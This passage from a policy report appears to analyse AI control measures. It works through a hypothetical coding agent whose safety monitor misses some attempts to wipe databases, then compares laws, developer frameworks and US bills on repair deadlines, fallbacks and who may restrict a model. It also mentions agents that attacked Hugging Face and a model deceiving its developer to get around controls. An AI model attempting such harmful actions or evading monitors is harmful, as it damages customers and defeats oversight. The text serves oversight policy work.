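| 02:00 | Software sees a new version name and makes the agent read-only | The method has no data on the new model, so the agent becomes read-only | 1% of new sessions go to the new model |
| 06:00 | About 1,700 read-only sessions have run | 3,000 simulated sessions finish without an attempt; the attempt rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | The new model has had about 17 sessions; no alarm |
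| 12:00 | Staff plant 500 attempts written by the new model; the monitor stops 250 and fails | The same test shows that the monitor may miss 54% of attempts; the method allows 37 full-permission sessions a day | About 42 sessions; no alarm |
| 18:00 | Engineers have adjusted the monitor, which stops 470 of 500 fresh attempts; the attempt rate is still untested | The monitor may now miss 8%; the method allows 250 sessions a day | About 67 sessions; no alarm |
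| 02:00 next day | 10,000 read-only sessions have run, with about two refused attempts | About 90 full-permission sessions have run; all others were read-only | 100 sessions, with a 1% chance that the monitor has stopped an attempt |

When the limits expire, the agent can't wipe any databases, but customers can no longer let it make changes. The fallback can also reveal attempts that the monitor might have missed, if the agent can still call its write tools and a permission gate refuses and logs each call. The old model would make two or more attempts on only about 2% of days, so two refusals in a day should make the operator suspicious. If the operator hides the tools from the agent instead, it may never try to use them.

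Recalculation allows about 0.002 harmful actions in the first day while giving a few customers full service. That result depends on the noon test. Carrying over the old monitor figure of 95% would have allowed 400 sessions a day from 06:00, causing harm at twice the rate the safety argument permits. The 06:00 simulation also showed no harmful attempts partly by luck, since a model this bad has a 45% chance of making at least one in 3,000 sessions.

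Staged release barely affects customers on the first day, and the service stays just within its safety argument. But if software raises the new model's share of traffic to 10% on the second day and 100% on the third whenever there has been no alarm, the model has a 90% chance of reaching full traffic before the monitor stops any attempt at a harmful action. The monitor would then let through one harmful action a day.

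If the new model had been as safe as the old one, the strict rule would have been worse for customers than staged release. It would have kept all of them on read-only tools for the seven-week test, and the model would still have had a one-in-five chance of failing. Staged release would have given almost all customers normal service.

If the old model is still available, the operator should start with a 1% release and cap each later stage at the recalculated figure. In this example, the noon test would have stopped any increase beyond 37 sessions a day and cut the first stage by more than half. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the operator cannot roll back, so the agent should start in read-only mode.

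## What laws and developers' policies now require

No current law requires an operator to follow rules like these. The main laws on frontier AI require developers to publish a description of how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Developers' own policies cover safeguards in more detail, but mostly for deciding whether to release a model. They contain much less about what to do when a safeguard fails months after release.

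The table compares the main laws and policies on six questions from the nuclear format. The EU column covers the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The last three columns cover version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025).

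| | EU Code | State laws | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a quantity limited? | Risk levels that the developer defines | Thresholds that the developer defines | No fixed level; the company must make a strong argument for safety | Capability levels called High and Critical | Capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds |
| How often does anyone check? | A new report at least every six months for the most capable models | Yearly framework review (California); yearly outside audit (Illinois) | A risk report every three to six months | Automated tests as models change, plus deeper reviews | Regular early-warning tests |
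| Is there a repair deadline? | None | None | None | None | None |
| Is a fallback mandatory? | The developer must act on an unacceptable risk, but chooses how | Only if the developer's own framework includes one | No | No release at High without enough safeguards; no set fallback for a running service | The company writes a response plan |
| Who authorises a restart? | The developer, after a new risk assessment | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
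| What happens on a model update? | The developer updates its report before releasing a change that undermines the old one | California: a published report for a new or substantially modified model | A comparison with the last risk report | Automated tests; the company can reopen old assessments | A new assessment if capability rises materially |

These laws set deadlines only for reporting incidents, so a developer can meet them all without repairing anything.

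### Europe's Code and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and gives a developer one way to show that it meets these duties. A signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a "model report" that explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The signatory also defines its own risk levels and must leave a safety margin below the level it considers unacceptable.

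The Code comes closer than the other instruments to requiring requalification. A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. If a deliberate change to a released model is the reason, the developer has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. (The AI Act's "substantial modification" rule, described earlier, applies to high-risk systems instead.)

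The weak point is that the developer judges whether a change matters. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, and a developer with that expectation would probably see no reason to revisit its report.

The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

| Incident involving the model | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
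| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the five-day rule had applied to the Hugging Face attack, the five days would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the intrusion, not on 11 July, when the intrusion began. Slow detection therefore delays the duty to report, just as it delays a completion time that starts at discovery.

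Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers give the Commission clear authority to reduce a deployment. But the Act sets no threshold at which the Commission must use them, so a developer cannot know in advance which fault would lead to a recall.

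### California, New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets developers design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives the state ways to check it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

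Under California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months.

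A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote completion times and fallback modes into its framework, California could in principle enforce them, which also gives the company a reason to leave them out. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. That decision could affect operating limits more than anything in the statute.

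Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which means roughly more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The only incident that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

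A safeguard can therefore be broken for a long time before anyone has to report it. In the hypothetical coding-agent service, whose figures are all assumptions, a monitor that was broken for a year would let through about 73 harmful actions. If each one wiped a customer's database but nobody was hurt, California law would probably not require a report of any of them. SB 53's duties also fall on the company that trained the model, so a business that only runs a coding agent on someone else's model may have none.

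New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. The act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident.

These reporting deadlines are all too long to serve as completion times. With the coding agent's monitor down, about 0.6 more harmful actions would get through in 72 hours and about 2.9 in 15 days, but the risk budget for the whole outage is 0.02. This isn't a flaw in the deadlines, which lawmakers wrote to inform governments, but it does mean that an operator can't treat reporting on time as evidence of safety.

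Illinois has added a requirement for annual audits by independent third parties, which Mondaq's *Washington Report* for July 2026 describes as the first state requirement of its kind. Auditors could use a year of records to check whether staff ran the daily tests and met the repair times, but only if the developer had set such times. A yearly check would be far too infrequent for finding broken monitors, because a fault that began at a random time would go unseen for six months on average.

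### Developers' own policies

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaces the AI Safety Levels that once determined required safeguards with a requirement to analyse the risks and make a strong case that they are acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI policy writer critical of the change, describes the new procedure in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. When it releases a model, it explains how the risks differ from those in the last report. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to provide this update after realising that one is needed.

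An agent with wide permissions can do a lot in 30 days. If the worst replacement model in the earlier coding-agent example ran internally until the comparison was due, about 30 harmful actions would get past the monitor. Anthropic has safeguards for internal use, but the reporting schedule can't serve as one. Mowshowitz also points out that models now arrive about every two months, so a full report may be out of date soon after it appears.

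Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Neither requirement sets how long a deployed model may keep running after one of those safeguards fails.

The 2025 version also included automated tests meant to keep pace with models that are updated often without full retraining, supplemented by in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

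OpenAI then addressed training in more detail, publishing guidelines on safety cases in September 2026 and an account of stage-by-stage reviews in November. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment. Extending them to training is sensible, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a research evaluation and were not serving customers. But the engineer on duty also needs instructions for what to do if the monitor stops overnight, which a safety case that managers approve before the run does not by itself provide.

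In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder for California to enforce.

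Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that concern it most, which resembles a trip setting inside a safety limit. The response is slower than at a nuclear plant, where operators immediately start on a response that is already written down. When a model reaches an alert threshold, company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong.

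No developer appears to publish a full operating specification for a deployed AI service, with limits, monitoring intervals, completion times and fallback modes in one place. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers don't publish even a "concept of operations", a more general document that sets out who controls a system, what they may do and what information they receive, so the researchers had to assemble one from safety frameworks, model documentation, risk reports and laws.

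OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August 2026 comes closest to setting operating limits and fallback conditions for a deployed system, since it has both a time limit and a default action. But it covers training, evaluation and certain uses of tools, and what OpenAI has published about it is not a set of limits for a public service.

### Nobody named to restrict a model

Carlucci and colleagues used the document they had assembled to ask who is responsible for each control. In June 2026 they reported that the published record was incomplete or inconsistent on about 50 points. It was fairly detailed on monitoring, sandboxes and code review, but much less so on who decides the policies that those safeguards enforce.

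The researchers found four actions that the documents describe without naming anyone to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on who and what has access;
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model;
- reporting incidents.

The record names someone who may expand a deployment by allowing temporary use before an audit, but no one who may scale one back.

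The researchers caution that their finding covers only public documents, and that developers may have assigned all these responsibilities internally without disclosing the names. They also accept that other analysts working from the same sources might produce a different list. The gap is still hard to excuse for risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because the law already requires both and outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible for them.

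Newer documents fill part of the gap. Under OpenAI's August rule, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause suspicious activity, so identifiable people have a duty to stop it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's version 3.0 gives a veto to the company's chief science officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. But those vetoes apply to big advances in capability, so they again concern whether to go further.

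Unclear authority can delay an urgent response. If the coding agent's monitor failed and staff spent an hour finding someone who could restrict the service, they would use 40% of the risk budget before acting. A company could easily fix this by publishing which role has that authority, if not the person's name, and letting the engineer on duty act alone.

### The dispute over binding limits

Developers once accepted firmer conditions, at least in their written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient.

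In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without strong ones. It still commits to holding back if it has a significant lead. It also plans to match competitors that have strong safeguards, but it won't delay indefinitely if a considerable effort to do so fails. OpenAI had already reserved a similar option. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections.

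Mowshowitz replies that the old levels were valuable because they bound Anthropic, which had to follow them even when they became burdensome, or at least admit that it hadn't. He argues that a company that writes and judges its own argument can nearly always convince itself. He notes that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic disagrees and believes the new version still puts pressure on the company to reduce risk.

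Mowshowitz also criticizes the new policy for dropping the measures that kept Anthropic physically able to pause or restrict its models. He worries that a company without that ability will not even consider doing so. The suspension of Fable 5 four months later, when Anthropic had no way to restrict only foreign users, gave his worry some support.

He also objects that Anthropic calls its planned safeguards "public goals" rather than commitments, and asks whether this was to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act. This is speculation about motive, but the incentive exists because California penalises a developer for breaking its framework, not for having a vague one.

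The competitive argument is weak when applied to operating limits during repairs. The coding agent's monitor fails about seven times a year. If each repair took 12 hours and the agent was read-only throughout, customers would be without full service for about 1% of the year, which is unlikely to let a less careful rival take over the market.

The argument is much stronger for updates. The earlier test of a new model's attempt rate took seven weeks at full traffic. An operator that received a new model every two months and stayed in read-only mode during each test would be in that mode about 80% of the time, while its competitors sold a working product. A company can reasonably refuse to accept this unless its competitors do too, but it has much less excuse for refusing a repair deadline.

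Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, concludes that governments must set the standards. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the research group FAR.AI, asked Senate leaders to make government standards and independent audits mandatory. They also wanted states to remain free to go further.

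A common standard would answer the competitive argument, because a rival would face the same seven weeks. Regulators would still lack a sound basis for choosing a numerical limit. A government that set a maximum rate of harmful attempts today would rely on the same poor estimates as the developers. It could, however, already require a named person with authority to restrict a service, or a fallback that staff have practised.

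The federal government has been inconsistent about its role. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5. An August paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) claims that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. The group is campaigning for legislation, which gives it an interest in making this claim, but the Fable 5 order did leave Anthropic without a published standard to meet.

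### Outside examiners and the power to stop a model

Several proposals in Congress would give outsiders a larger role. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would have the Department of Commerce license independent organisations to assess developers. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), the assessors would judge whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is closer to a test of adequacy than Americans for Responsible Innovation's criticism suggests, although a very useful model could pass it while posing considerable risk.

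The bill also covers more incidents than California's law. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that three of the four incident categories require no harm, and that the reporting deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. The Commerce Department could intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill.

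Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the terms, which Politico first reported in October. Registered evaluators would periodically assess developers, who could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Only a federal judge could then suspend the model, at the department's request, and only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

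The high threshold and the judge protect developers from an order like the one that suspended Fable 5, but they also make the procedure far too slow and narrow to serve as a fallback. In the coding-agent example, even the worst model, which caused one harmful action a day, would probably never reach the threshold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

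The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the means to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). A duty to keep those means would meet Mowshowitz's complaint about the Anthropic policy. It would be more useful if developers also had to practise using them, since a stop command can arrive late or leave processes running, as in the earlier examples.

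*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, draws more directly on nuclear regulation. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to their facilities and models, as government inspectors do at nuclear plants and large banks. Because the proposal names no author, its political weight is hard to judge, but the idea of resident examiners deserves attention on its merits.

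On-site examiners could watch a repair as it happened and ask why it was taking so long, while a yearly auditor would see only the records. The examiners also would not depend on the developer for pay. But they could enforce only written limits, and hazard levels alone would not set a deadline for completing the repair.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to override only weaker state laws. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, so the bills may change considerably.

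Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have developers report failures of critical safeguards as well as loss of control and dangerous cyber incidents. If the final rules treated a blocking monitor as critical, a developer would have to report its failure even if the cause was an ordinary equipment fault and no harm followed. Regulators could then track how often such monitors fail and how long repairs take, which are both assumed figures in the coding-agent example.
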